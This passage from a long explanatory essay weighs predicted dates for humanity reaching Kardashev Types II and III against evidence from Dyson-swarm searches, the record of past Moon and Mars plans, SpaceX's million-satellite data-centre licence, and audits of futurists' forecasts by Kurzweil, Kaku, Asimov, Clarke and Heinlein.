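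Armstrong and Sandberg cite a much longer estimate from a 1981 paper by William Newman and Carl Sagan, which put the time to settle the galaxy's disc at 50 million to one billion years. Newman and Sagan treated settlement as diffusion, in which growing populations gradually spread to neighbouring stars. To reach the far edge in 50 million years, settlers would need to advance at only about 0.15 per cent of the speed of light. The gap between the models' estimates comes more from their assumptions about what settlers do after arriving than from their assumptions about propulsion.

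Future Timeline's date for Type III, the year 1,000,000, is possible on direct routes, since ships would need to average about 8 per cent of the speed of light to reach the far edge of the galaxy. Kaku's earliest figure, 100,000 years from now, would require 77 per cent and an immediate start. At those speeds, the last ships would arrive with no time left to build swarms, though a civilisation could pass the threshold of 10^36 watts before it reached every star. Neither date breaks a physical law, but by Newman and Sagan's range, settlement could happen much later even if people chose to spread.

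### What astronomers have found

Astronomers have looked for Dyson swarms mainly by their heat. Wright points out that unless a swarm hides nearly all its star's light, the extra infrared is much easier to detect than the missing starlight. Serious searches began with IRAS, an infrared satellite launched in 1983. The satellite found about a million sources, and Dyson told BBVA OpenMind that the search had failed because natural infrared sources are so common. Young stars inside clouds of warm dust, for example, can look much like stars inside swarms.

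Richard Carrigan's *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) used spectra from the IRAS satellite to distinguish Dyson spheres from natural objects that resemble them. IRAS could have detected a complete swarm around a star like the Sun out to about 1,000 light years, a region with a million such stars. Carrigan was left with four good candidates, and Wright reports that all four were probably distant red giants. Another search found no good candidates among 384 nearby stars similar to the Sun.

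Project Hephaistos combined newer infrared surveys with the Gaia space telescope's measurements of the distances to stars. In 2024 Suazo and colleagues searched about five million stars and reported seven candidate Dyson swarms, all around small red dwarfs. Radio astronomers soon found radio sources close to three of the seven. These sources are probably distant, dusty galaxies that lie behind the stars and supply the extra infrared.

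A Type III civilisation should be easier to notice, since a whole galaxy would glow with waste heat. The G-HAT project (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) used NASA's WISE telescope to examine about 100,000 galaxies. In 2015 Griffith and colleagues reported that in none of them could a civilisation be turning more than 85 per cent of the starlight into heat at the wavelengths WISE measures. Fifty galaxies gave off enough infrared for the share to be above 50 per cent, but natural dust can produce the same effect. Wright reviewed this and three other searches of galaxies and found no particularly good candidates for Type III.

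These results are good evidence that galaxies almost entirely enclosed by warm swarms are rare. They are much weaker evidence about civilisations that use a few per cent of their stars' light. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) notes that waste heat reveals a swarm only while it is intact and absorbs a large share of its star's light. Its formula for the fraction of stars with a detectable swarm is

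f = Γτ

where Γ is the rate at which swarms appear per star and τ is how long each one lasts. Suppose a survey shows that fewer than one star in a million has a swarm. If swarms last ten million years, then fewer than one appears per ten trillion years of a star's life. If they collapse after 1,000 years, they could be 10,000 times as common and the survey would give the same result. The paper suggests a way to look for the short-lived ones, which is to search a cubic metre of lunar soil for microscopic fragments that have drifted between the stars.

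Armstrong and Sandberg argue that fast probes make the lack of visitors more puzzling. Probes travelling at half the speed of light from about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached the Milky Way by now if they had set out two billion years ago. Perhaps nobody else exists within that distance, the machines are harder to build than the paper assumes, or energy use stops growing, as Mullan and Haqq-Misra suggest. If civilisations are rare, the empty sky is no evidence against a human Dyson swarm, but if others tried and failed, humanity will probably reach Types II and III later than the projected dates, or never.

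## Space settlement plans compared with what was flown

Past space programmes offer some evidence on whether anyone will pay for a Dyson swarm or keep to a schedule, which can't be settled by physics. Since the first Moon landing in 1969, presidents, NASA and SpaceX have repeatedly set dates for sending people back to the Moon or on to Mars. Every date that has passed went by without a landing. Over the same period, launches became about 20 times cheaper, and one company put more than 11,000 satellites into orbit.

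### Mars in the 1980s

Wernher von Braun, the German-born engineer who later led the development of the Saturn V Moon rocket, published a detailed study of a Mars expedition in *Das Marsprojekt* (1952). Seventy people would travel in ten ships, and 46 reusable ferry rockets would make 950 flights from Earth to supply them with parts and fuel. Von Braun wanted to show that the trip was technically possible, but in *Collier's* magazine in 1954 he wrote that people would need a century or more to get ready.

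Apollo made Wernher von Braun more ambitious. In August 1969, two weeks after the first Moon landing, he presented a Mars plan to the Space Task Group, President Nixon's committee on NASA's future. Two ships with nuclear engines would leave in November 1981 and reach Mars in August 1982. That forecast failed more than 40 years ago, though his more cautious one from 1954 could still prove right.

The group's report, *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), offered Nixon three main options that differed in pace. The fastest would have put people on Mars in 1983 and the second in 1986, while the third left the date open. The faster options also included a base for 50 people in Earth orbit by 1980. Meeting the 1980s dates would have required NASA's budget to roughly double from about $4 billion a year, but it fell to about $3 billion by 1974. In 1972 Nixon approved the reusable Space Shuttle,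 but not the Mars expedition.

### O'Neill's colonies

*The Colonization of Space*, a 1974 article in *Physics Today* by the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill, proposed that people live inside huge rotating cylinders, where the spin would replace gravity. The first would house 10,000 people, in 1988 at the earliest. By 2008, a cylinder 32 kilometres long might hold up to 20 million. NASA sponsored a study of O'Neill's ideas in 1975.

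O'Neill thought the first colony would cost about as much as Apollo, because most of its material would come from the Moon. He suggested that the colonists earn money by building satellites to collect solar power and beam it to Earth, but no electricity company ordered one.

### Returning to the Moon

In July 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed a permanent return to the Moon, followed by a journey to Mars. The next year he set 2019, the 50th anniversary of the first Moon landing, as the deadline for reaching Mars. Cost estimates were roughly $500 billion over two or three decades, and Congress refused to fund the plan.

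President George W. Bush announced in 2004 that Americans would return to the Moon by 2020. In 2009, a review panel led by the aerospace executive Norman Augustine found that NASA couldn't land anyone until well into the 2030s, if ever, on the budget it expected. President Obama moved to cancel the programme in 2010. In 2019, Vice President Mike Pence told NASA to land by 2024 instead of its own target of 2028. This effort became the Artemis programme.

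NASA's target for landing astronauts on the Moon is 2028 again, and the landing has moved from Artemis III to Artemis IV. In October 2025, Artemis III was still the landing mission and was scheduled for mid-2027, although a NASA safety panel had warned that it could be "years late" (Cardenas and Donaldson, 2025, *SpaceX launches Starship megarocket on successful test flight*). A year later, Artemis III still had a 2027 date but was no longer going to the Moon, so comparing only the mission's name and year would miss the delay. NASA now describes Artemis III as a 14-day test in Earth orbit, where astronauts will practise docking with landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin.

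The Artemis 3 test flight has no firm launch date, according to Wall's *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* (2026). NASA also hasn't decided which company's lander to use for the moon landing planned for 2028. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* reports that managers will delay the choice as long as they can, in case either company runs into trouble. Outside experts doubt the 2028 date, according to Geo News' *NASA Artemis III explained* (2026).

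### Musk's dates for Mars

Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 to settle Mars. In a 2011 interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, he said the company could put a person there in ten years at best and 15 to 20 at worst. In *Making Life Multi-Planetary*, his 2017 presentation to the International Astronautical Congress, he planned to land two cargo ships in 2022 and to send people in 2024. He called the 2022 date aspirational. In December 2020 he said he was "highly confident" of a crewed landing in about six years. In September 2024 he said that uncrewed Starships would leave in 2026 and that people would follow in 2028 if those ships landed safely.

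His best case has therefore stayed four to ten years away since 2011. His worst case from that first interview, 2026 to 2031, hasn't fully passed and is still the most defensible of his early dates.

In February 2026, Musk wrote that SpaceX's priority had shifted from a city on Mars to one on the Moon. He said SpaceX might build the Moon city in less than ten years, whereas the Mars city would take more than 20. He expected work on the Mars city to begin in five to seven years.

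### The plans against the outcomes

| Plan | Year stated | Target year | What happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy: people on the Moon | 1961 | 1969 | Apollo 11 landed in July 1969 |
| Von Braun: people on Mars | 1969 | 1982 | Nobody has gone |
| Space Task Group: people on Mars | 1969 | 1983 or 1986 | Nobody has gone |
| Space Task Group: 50 people in an orbital base | 1969 | 1980 | The International Space Station usually houses seven |
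| O'Neill: a colony of 10,000 | 1974 | 1988 at the earliest | Nobody has built one |
| George H. W. Bush: people on Mars | 1990 | 2019 | Nobody has gone |
| George W. Bush: return to the Moon | 2004 | 2020 | No landing |
| Pence: return to the Moon | 2019 | 2024 | No landing; NASA aims for 2028 |
| Musk: a person on Mars, best case | 2011 | 2021 | Nobody has gone |
| SpaceX: an uncrewed Dragon capsule on Mars | 2016 | 2018 | SpaceX dropped the plan in 2017 |
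| Musk: two cargo ships on Mars | 2017 | 2022 | None launched |
| Musk: people leave for Mars | 2017 | 2024 | Nobody has gone |
| Musk: uncrewed Starships leave for Mars | 2024 | 2026 | None launched |
| SpaceX: half of its first 4,425 licensed Starlink satellites | 2018 | 2024 | SpaceX passed this number about two years early |

Only two of the 14 plans, Apollo and Starlink, met their dates. Both had steady funding. Apollo's came from a government in a race with the Soviet Union, and Starlink's came from investors who expected customers to pay for internet access. NASA received about 4.4 per cent of federal spending in 1966, compared with less than 0.5 per cent in recent years.

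Political support also has to last longer than most politicians stay in office. The government plans for Mars in the table needed 13 to 29 years, and an American president can serve only two four-year terms. Kennedy's plan took eight years and survived two changes of president.

SpaceX's Mars dates slipped mainly for technical reasons. Several Starships exploded in 2025, including one on the ground. Musk considers a reusable heat shield the hardest problem. Cardenas and Donaldson report that he compared Starship with the Space Shuttle, whose heat shield took nine months to refurbish between flights.

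A paying customer helps a space project but can't prevent rocket delays. In 2018, the Japanese businessman Yusaku Maezawa booked a Starship flight around the Moon, planned for 2023. He cancelled in 2024 because he still had no launch date. Dennis Tito, the first space tourist, has a similar booking with no definite date, according to Mediafax's *SpaceX a lansat cea mai mare și mai performantă navă Starship*.

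### Cheaper launches and more satellites

In 1972 NASA expected a Space Shuttle flight to cost $10.5 million and carry up to 29.5 tonnes, or about $2,200 per kilogram in 2018 dollars. Planners envisioned roughly 50 flights a year, but the Shuttle never flew more than nine. *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (2018), by the NASA engineer Harry Jones, put the Shuttle's actual cost at $54,500 per kilogram, compared with $2,720 for SpaceX's Falcon 9.

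Falcon 9 therefore came close to the price NASA had promised for the Shuttle, but more than 30 years late. Jones divided the list price by the most the rocket can lift when SpaceX doesn't recover the booster, so a kilogram costs more on a normal flight. Most of the fall in launch prices came in one step, and Falcon 9's list price rose from $62 million in 2018 to about $70 million by 2025. A timeline therefore can't treat launch cost as a smooth trend like the price of computing.

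Rocket reuse went further than many in the industry expected. In 2013 Richard Bowles, a sales executive at the European launch company Arianespace, dismissed it as a dream. SpaceX landed its first Falcon 9 booster in December 2015 and reused one in 2017. By the end of 2025, one booster had flown more than 30 times. Falcon 9 now carries 80 per cent of everything people send into space, according to Naked Science's *Первая попытка полного спасения ракеты в истории наполовину не удалась* (2026).

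Satellite numbers grew even faster. SpaceX launched its first batch of 60 Starlinks in May 2019. In February 2026 it had about 9,400 working ones, more than half of the 16,910 satellites that the European Space Agency counted in orbit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026). By late November just over 11,000 Starlinks were in space, about a quarter of the 42,000 for which SpaceX had sought approval.

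### Starship at the end of 2026

Starship is the fully reusable rocket that SpaceX needs for its Moon, Mars and data-centre plans. On 28 September 2019, Musk said he hoped to reach orbit within six months. Seven years later, on 28 September 2026, Starship first reached a stable orbit on its 14th test flight and released 26 Starlink satellites. Профиль's *SpaceX не выполнила "двойной захват" ускорителя и корабля в 15-м пуске Starship* (2026) gives Starship's designed capacity as more than 100 tonnes when fully reused.

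The 15th flight, in mid-November, carried another 26 satellites. Infostart's *Történelmet írt a SpaceX, épségben visszatért a Starship* (2026) reports that SpaceX lost the booster in the Gulf of Mexico, but the launch tower caught the upper stage after more than 22 hours in space. It was the first Starship upper stage recovered intact at its launch site. The satellites weigh about two tonnes each, so the flight delivered about 52 tonnes, about half the designed capacity.

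SpaceX now has to show that it can fly the recovered stage again quickly and refuel one Starship from another in orbit. A Starship uses almost all its propellant to reach orbit, so it can't go on to the Moon or Mars without refuelling. None of the four flights between May and mid-November 2026 included a propellant transfer between ships.

### A million satellites and Kardashev II

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, to approve up to a million orbiting data centres. On the first page of the application's narrative, SpaceX calls the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", as quoted in the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). In the rest of the sentence, which Forrester (2026) quotes in *SpaceX wants 1m extra satellites*, SpaceX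 also promises to support AI for billions of people and a "multi-planetary future" for humanity.

The constellation would be enormous by present standards, but its power would be negligible on the Kardashev scale. Each satellite's solar panels would generate up to 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Its computers would use 120 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk's 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. The table multiplies both figures by a million.

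| Quantity | Power in watts | Share of Type II (10^26 watts) |
|---|---|---|
| Computers on a million satellites | 1.2 × 10^11 | 1.2 × 10^-15 |
| Peak solar power of a million satellites | 2.5 × 10^11 | 2.5 × 10^-15 |
| Humanity today | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^-13 |
| A millionth of the Sun's output | 3.9 × 10^20 | 3.9 × 10^-6 |

At peak power, the satellites would supply one part in 400 trillion of what a Type II civilisation uses and raise humanity's K value by about 0.0005. The computers alone would still use more than twice the electricity that all the world's data centres used in 2025, by Gurses' estimate.

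Musk acknowledged some of this gap when he announced that SpaceX was acquiring his AI company xAI. SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI* reproduces his statement that even a millionth of the Sun's energy is over a million times what civilisation uses. The actual multiple is about 19 million.

The constellation's power would have to double 48 or 49 times to reach Type II. If it doubled every year after 2040, that would happen around 2089. If it doubled every 15 years, as the world economy has in recent decades, it would take more than 700 years. Adding a fixed amount each year would take far longer. In the application's example, Starships launch a million tonnes of satellites a year, adding 100 gigawatts of computing power annually. At that rate, reaching Type II would take 10^15 years, far longer than the Sun will shine.

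That example is itself far beyond what SpaceX has flown. At 100 tonnes per launch, a million tonnes a year would take 10,000 flights, or 27 a day. The example also assumes 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, so a 120-kilowatt satellite would have to weigh 1.2 tonnes, less than the Starlinks that Starship carried in November.

### The licence and its deadlines

The FCC approved the constellation on 25 November 2026, less than ten months after SpaceX applied. SpaceX had asked it to waive the usual deployment deadlines, and the approval sets four of its own. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) lists them as one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and one million by 2040.

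To meet the last deadline, SpaceX would have to add 250,000 satellites a year from 2038 to 2040, even if it met the one before. Its factory near Seattle was making about 70 Starlinks a week in early 2026, according to Universe Today. At that pace, a million satellites would take 275 years. Production would have to rise almost 70-fold to reach 250,000 a year.

The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for satellites below 600 kilometres, and the company must submit a final plan before it launches any higher. In the sample layout in SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), all 998,240 satellites orbit above 680 kilometres. Unless the layout changes, SpaceX still needs approval of a debris plan for almost the entire constellation.

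SpaceX expects to launch the first data-centre satellites "as early as 2028", according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. In its FCC application, SpaceX also estimated that orbit could become the cheapest place for large-scale AI computing within two to three years, according to Space Connect. Others working on the idea give later dates. Google judged in a 2025 paper that orbital data centres could become economically viable by the mid-2030s. Jeff Bezos expected large ones within 20 years. In October 2026, Google launched a small test satellite with four AI chips and 1,000 watts of solar power. A test of that size can show whether the chips survive in orbit, but it provides little evidence about the cost of a million satellites.

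### How far the record applies to a world with advanced AI

Some of the 14 plans overlap, so they amount to fewer than 14 independent tests. Von Braun and the Space Task Group proposed much the same expedition, and several of Musk's dates depend on one late rocket. The table also consists of famous plans, which tend to be more ambitious than routine satellite and probe launches. The record is still good evidence that an announced date for settling another world is closer to the earliest possible date than to the most likely one. But the delays vary too much to provide a standard correction. Pence's five-year timeline for a Moon landing has grown to at least nine years, while Musk's six-month estimate for reaching orbit became seven years.

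All these plans also date from a time when people did nearly all the design and construction. Defenders of faster timelines can reasonably reply that human-level AI would change this. Machines could do the engineering work that makes rockets expensive. Robots need no air, food or journey home, so an automated mine on Mercury would avoid much of what made O'Neill's colonies and Musk's Mars city difficult. Funding could also be less of an obstacle. NASA's spending peaked in 1966 at about 0.7 per cent of US output, and the same budget would be about 0.0007 per cent of an economy 1,000 times larger.

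This reply is strongest for plans that failed for lack of money, such as the Mars landings planned for the 1980s. It is weaker for Starship, because SpaceX had money and skilled staff but still had to fly and lose rockets to find their faults. AI could reduce the number of tests with better simulations, and robots could build replacements sooner. Neither would shorten the 26-month wait between good launch opportunities to Mars, or the months of travel before anyone learns whether a ship can land there.

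AI may also provide the customer that O'Neill's colonies lacked. Companies already pay for enormous amounts of computing, and local opposition to data centres gives them a reason to consider orbit. But they'll buy computing in orbit only if it costs less or is available sooner than on Earth. That depends first on how cheaply SpaceX can fly Starship, and on whether the satellites can shed their heat, which the US Government Accountability Office identified as a significant challenge in April 2026.

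## How futurists' dated predictions have scored

Predictions about everyday technology are often harder to score than a Moon landing, which everyone can agree did or didn't happen by the announced year. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published in 1999, Kurzweil predicted that people in 2009 would use displays built into eyeglasses. Some such displays existed by then, so Kurzweil counted the prediction as correct. In a 2022 review of futurists, the blogger Dan Luu counted it as wrong, because pilots already wore head-mounted displays in 1999 and limited use ten years later was no great change. Because of disagreements like this, Kurzweil once put his own accuracy at 94 per cent, while Luu put it at 7 per cent.

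### How scoring choices change the result

To score a futurist, someone has to collect the predictions, divide them into separate claims, compare each claim with what happened and add up the results.

Many futurists' scores are flattering because of how their predictions were collected. Futurists tend to quote their successes, and Luu points out that one who makes 500 predictions with 4 per cent accuracy still has 20 correct ones to quote. To avoid choosing people for their successes, he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Arb Research, which scored three science-fiction writers, collected every prediction it could find in 475 of their texts, about a third of their nonfiction. Holden Karnofsky commissioned that project while he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and describes it in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022).

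How a text is divided into claims also affects the score. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One audit counted this as two predictions. An assessor marked the first false and the second true, which gave a failed forecast half marks, but later questioned why the audit had split them. The effect is larger if the scorer divides successes and failures differently. Suppose a futurist makes two groups of four linked claims, one all right and the other all wrong. The score is four out of eight if every claim counts, but four out of five if the failed group counts as a single mistake.

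Software doesn't divide texts into predictions consistently either. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer asked OpenAI's o1 model to extract the predictions from one newspaper article by Isaac Asimov, and it found between 12 and 17, depending on the run. In a typical run, ten predictions matched ones Arb had found, and the model gave seven of those the same score as Arb. The model's scores were generally harsher before Spicer adjusted the instructions.

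When a prediction is vague, whoever scores it has to decide what it meant. A statement that something "may" happen is true whatever happens, so Luu leaves such statements out. Other vague predictions come true only if they are read in a way that makes them trivial. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to be in people's clothing and surroundings. John Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), notes that smartphones could count as a success, but that they were already on sale when Kurzweil spoke.

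Whether a near miss counts as a failure depends on what the prediction is for. If a technology predicted for 2009 arrives in 2011, the prediction is wrong as written, but an investor would have found it far more useful than one that never came true. A small difference in dates can also make a poor forecast correct. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 2020, and he won because Britain left at the end of that month.

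A fair score should also account for difficulty. Kurzweil's admirers often cite his 1990 prediction that portable computers would connect wirelessly to international libraries and databases. Rennie points out that in 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and exchange messages with strangers. Arb rated difficulty from 1, for something people already generally knew, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. These ratings are guesses about what people found obvious decades ago, but without them a forecaster could get a perfect score by predicting only things that were sure to happen.

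### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil published his first count in early 2010, after the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil replied that his 1999 book contained 108 predictions for 2009. He classed 89 as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. He rated another three as partly correct, two as about ten years early, and one as wrong, though he said he had meant that one as a joke.

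Rennie found some of Kurzweil's defences hard to accept. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, and in 2010 he claimed that many or most new chips were three-dimensional. A 2008 market survey forecast that such chips would reach only about 25 per cent of the memory market and 6 per cent of the rest by 2015. Kurzweil also stood by his prediction that people would commonly use translation software on phone calls, citing smartphone apps that appeared at the end of 2009.

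In a later count, Kurzweil judged 127 of 147 predictions correct, or 86 per cent, including twelve that were a year or two off.

Stuart Armstrong organised an independent check of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided them into 172 statements, which volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. Of the ratings from nine volunteers, 42 per cent were true or weakly true and 46 per cent were false or weakly false. A separate group on Youtopia, a website where volunteers earned points for good works, was harsher, with 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false. Armstrong also checked ten random predictions himself. He judged five at least partly true and four at least partly false, and couldn't classify the other.

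| Judge | Year predicted | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 2009 | Correct, or expected within a few years | 94% |
| Kurzweil, later count | Several | Correct, or off by a year or two | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 2019 | True or weakly true | 24% |
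| Luu | Mostly 2009 and 2019 | True as written | 7% |

The 2009 figures are imprecise. By Luu's count, the volunteers made 506 ratings, about three per prediction, and most volunteers rated only a minority of the statements. They could also get facts wrong, since someone who has never come across a product may assume that nobody uses it, which would lower Kurzweil's score. But such errors would have to be enormous to turn 42 per cent into 94 per cent.

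Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He thought even 30 per cent was much better than chance, because the predictions were so specific. That seems plausible, but there is no good way to work out what random guesses about 2009 would have scored.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the 1999 book's predictions for 2019. He divided them into 105 statements, and 34 assessors made 3,078 judgements. They rated 12 per cent as true, 12 per cent as weakly true, 15 per cent as weakly false and 52 per cent as false. They couldn't decide on the remaining 10 per cent. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) Kurzweil did much worse over 20 years than over ten.

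Luu calls the 12 per cent figure meaningless because assessors could skip predictions, so the totals give some predictions more weight than others. This mattered little in practice, since 24 of the 34 assessors rated every prediction, and Armstrong got the same percentages when he left out four who had skipped around.

Luu's broader point is sound, because 12 per cent of ratings is not the same as 12 per cent of predictions. He prefers to average each prediction's ratings, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), and count the prediction as true if the average rounds to 1. Only three of the 105 pass. This rule is very strict. A prediction that 29 of the 34 assessors call true and five call false averages 1.6 and fails. Six predictions count as true if the median rating is used instead, and 14 if the most common rating is used. The share of true predictions is therefore between 3 and 13 per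 cent, depending on the method.

The assessors gave their highest average rating to the prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue. This was hardly a technological forecast, although some people in 1999 did expect utopian changes. The second-highest rating went to the prediction that people would try to protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, but that databases would still record almost everything they did. That was a good forecast for 1999, when far less of daily life took place online.

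Five predictions were simply false, according to every assessor who rated them. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays worn over the eyes, and another was that people could enter a virtual environment with a fully convincing sense of touch. The other three were also about virtual contact between people, so the five failures are closer to one large mistake about virtual reality than to five independent ones. Successes can overlap too, since a forecaster who is right about cheaper chips can score separate points for laptops, phones and supercomputers.

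### How the failures of 2019 look in 2026

Some predictions that failed in 2019 look better in 2026. Kurzweil expected "virtual artists" to emerge in all the arts. Luu marked this as wrong for 2019, though he thought it might be technically true. Since then, programs that generate pictures, music and video have become widely available. Kurzweil also expected people to begin forming deep relationships with automated personalities, and companion chatbots have made such relationships much more common.

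His predictions about physical technology still look wrong. Chips use silicon transistors instead of the nanotube lattices he expected, paper books are far from obsolete, and most homes don't have a capable general-purpose robot. He expected that by 2019 computers would do most of the driving and the law would ban people from driving unassisted on highways. Driverless taxis now operate in some cities, but people still do most of the driving. He also predicted flying cars based on nanotechnology by 2026, and nobody sells one.

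In about 2020, a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed a similar pattern, in which Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but had generally done much better on software. Speech recognition and translation apps had become good enough only in the previous few years, and the commenter doubted that anyone in 1999 could have foreseen this by extending the methods of the time.

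Some readers think Kurzweil is right about what will happen but too early. They say that most of the predictions he made in 1999 for 2009 had come true by 2019. If so, he might be ten years early in general, or technology might take twice as long as he expects. His 1999 predictions for 2019 can show which is right. Most should be true by 2029 if he is ten years early, but only by 2039 if technology takes twice as long.

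Kurzweil's forecast for life expectancy fits neither explanation. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years, medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, so the event was 13 years away instead of ten. Luu finds that many of Kurzweil's dates move later like this, which a fixed correction can't account for.

Events outside technology can also change a score. Kurzweil's predictions that most teaching and most meetings would be remote came true for a time during the 2020 pandemic. The software had existed for years, roughly as he had predicted, but he had not foreseen that people would prefer to meet in person.

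### The methods Luu links to failure

Luu scored other futurists besides Kurzweil, and for comparison added people he remembered as good predictors.

| Predictor | What the score covers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku | First part of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
| Ray Kurzweil | Wikipedia's list of his predictions | 7% |
| Patrick Dixon, business futurist | *Futurewise* (1998) | 10% |
| Steve Yegge, software engineer | Nine predictions from 2004 | 50% |
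| Bryan Caplan, economist | 23 bets, by his own count | 100% |

Kaku's score matters here because popular timelines take several of their dates from him. He based *Visions* on interviews with more than 150 scientists and argued that this made it more reliable than one person's speculation. Luu stopped reading partway through, and he says that Kaku's accuracy would be 6 per cent if one prediction marked as half right were given full credit. This implies that Luu scored only about 17 predictions and that no other prediction earned any credit. The result is poor but very uncertain, and it covers forecasts for the decades around 2000, not Kaku's dates for the Kardashev types.

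To score Kurzweil, Luu used a list of predictions that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86 per cent figure. Luu judged four of 59 correct, or seven of 62 if some doubtful ones are included. He found most of the correct ones unadventurous, such as the predictions that there would be no global economic collapse and that cochlear implants, which help deaf people hear, would be widely used in 2019. Use of the implants had only continued to grow slowly.

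Luu thinks most of the futurists failed for similar reasons. They assumed exponential trends would continue and treated a favourite technology as the solution to almost every problem. They had shallow knowledge of many of the subjects they wrote about and rarely examined their old mistakes. Kaku, for example, expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020 and thought optical, molecular or DNA computers would have to replace silicon.

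A forecaster can get a trend right and still be wrong about its effects. Dixon correctly expected phone lines to become cheaper, and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. He also expected rapid growth in mobile phones, which gave people a reason not to want more lines.

Kurzweil's life-expectancy forecast started from too high a figure. He wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, but Luu puts the actual rise at about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, so it is weak evidence about the maximum human lifespan.

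Pessimists have made similar mistakes. Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When the famines didn't happen on that scale, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

The more accurate predictors mostly wrote about subjects they knew in detail. Yegge worked in the software industry and predicted moderate changes in it, mainly over five to ten years. Luu also admires internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s that correctly predicted the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system, but he couldn't score them because their predictions had no clear dates. Caplan usually bets against dramatic change, so his record is excellent but doesn't show what the future will look like.

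Luu's comparison is weak evidence about which methods work. He admits that choosing the good predictors from memory could bias the results, and their forecasts mostly covered shorter periods and narrower topics than the futurists' did. Deep knowledge of software might not have helped Yegge predict it 50 years ahead. The evidence that the futurists' methods don't work is stronger, since several of them relied on similar reasoning and none scored above 10 per cent.

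### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky wanted to know how well thoughtful people predict the distant future when nobody has selected them for being right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, and asked Arb to use only their nonfiction. The table covers predictions for 30 or more years ahead, and its last column counts ambiguous predictions and near misses as wrong.

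| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Share correct, ambiguous left out | Share correct, ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a crewed expedition. He also foresaw phones with screens on which people could study documents and read passages from books. But he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel increasingly a foot or two above the road. Clarke correctly predicted that satellites would let people reach friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their friends' location, but he wrongly expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983.

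Heinlein did worst, especially on hard predictions, where he got one right and 16 wrong. Some of his successes are also less impressive in context. For example, he predicted that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, but elsewhere he wrote that medicine would conquer colds, cancer and tooth decay, so one of the two predictions about colds was bound to be right.

Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were all more accurate about what technology would be able to do than about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Asimov was right on 73 per cent of his purely technological predictions, leaving out the ambiguous ones, and on 32 per cent of the rest. The figures were 51 and 40 per cent for Clarke, and 41 and 19 per cent for Heinlein. Asimov's 73 per cent comes from only 15 predictions, but Clarke and Heinlein also did better on technology. This suggests that a timeline's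 predictions about what machines will be able to do are more reliable than its predictions about how people will live.

Arb's figures are much less informative about dates. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb assigned each of these the average time span of that author's dated predictions. The three writers made only 18 difficult predictions about technology that had a definite date and a clear outcome. Eleven were correct, five by Asimov and six by Clarke.

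### Whether the record is "fine"

Karnofsky thinks the three writers look "fine". He calls Asimov quite impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein unserious, and sees no sign in the results that long-range prediction is hopeless. He also argues that current forecasts of advanced AI deserve more trust than the writers' casual remarks, because researchers spend thousands of hours on them, consider counterarguments and state probabilities. Luu disagrees with almost all of this.

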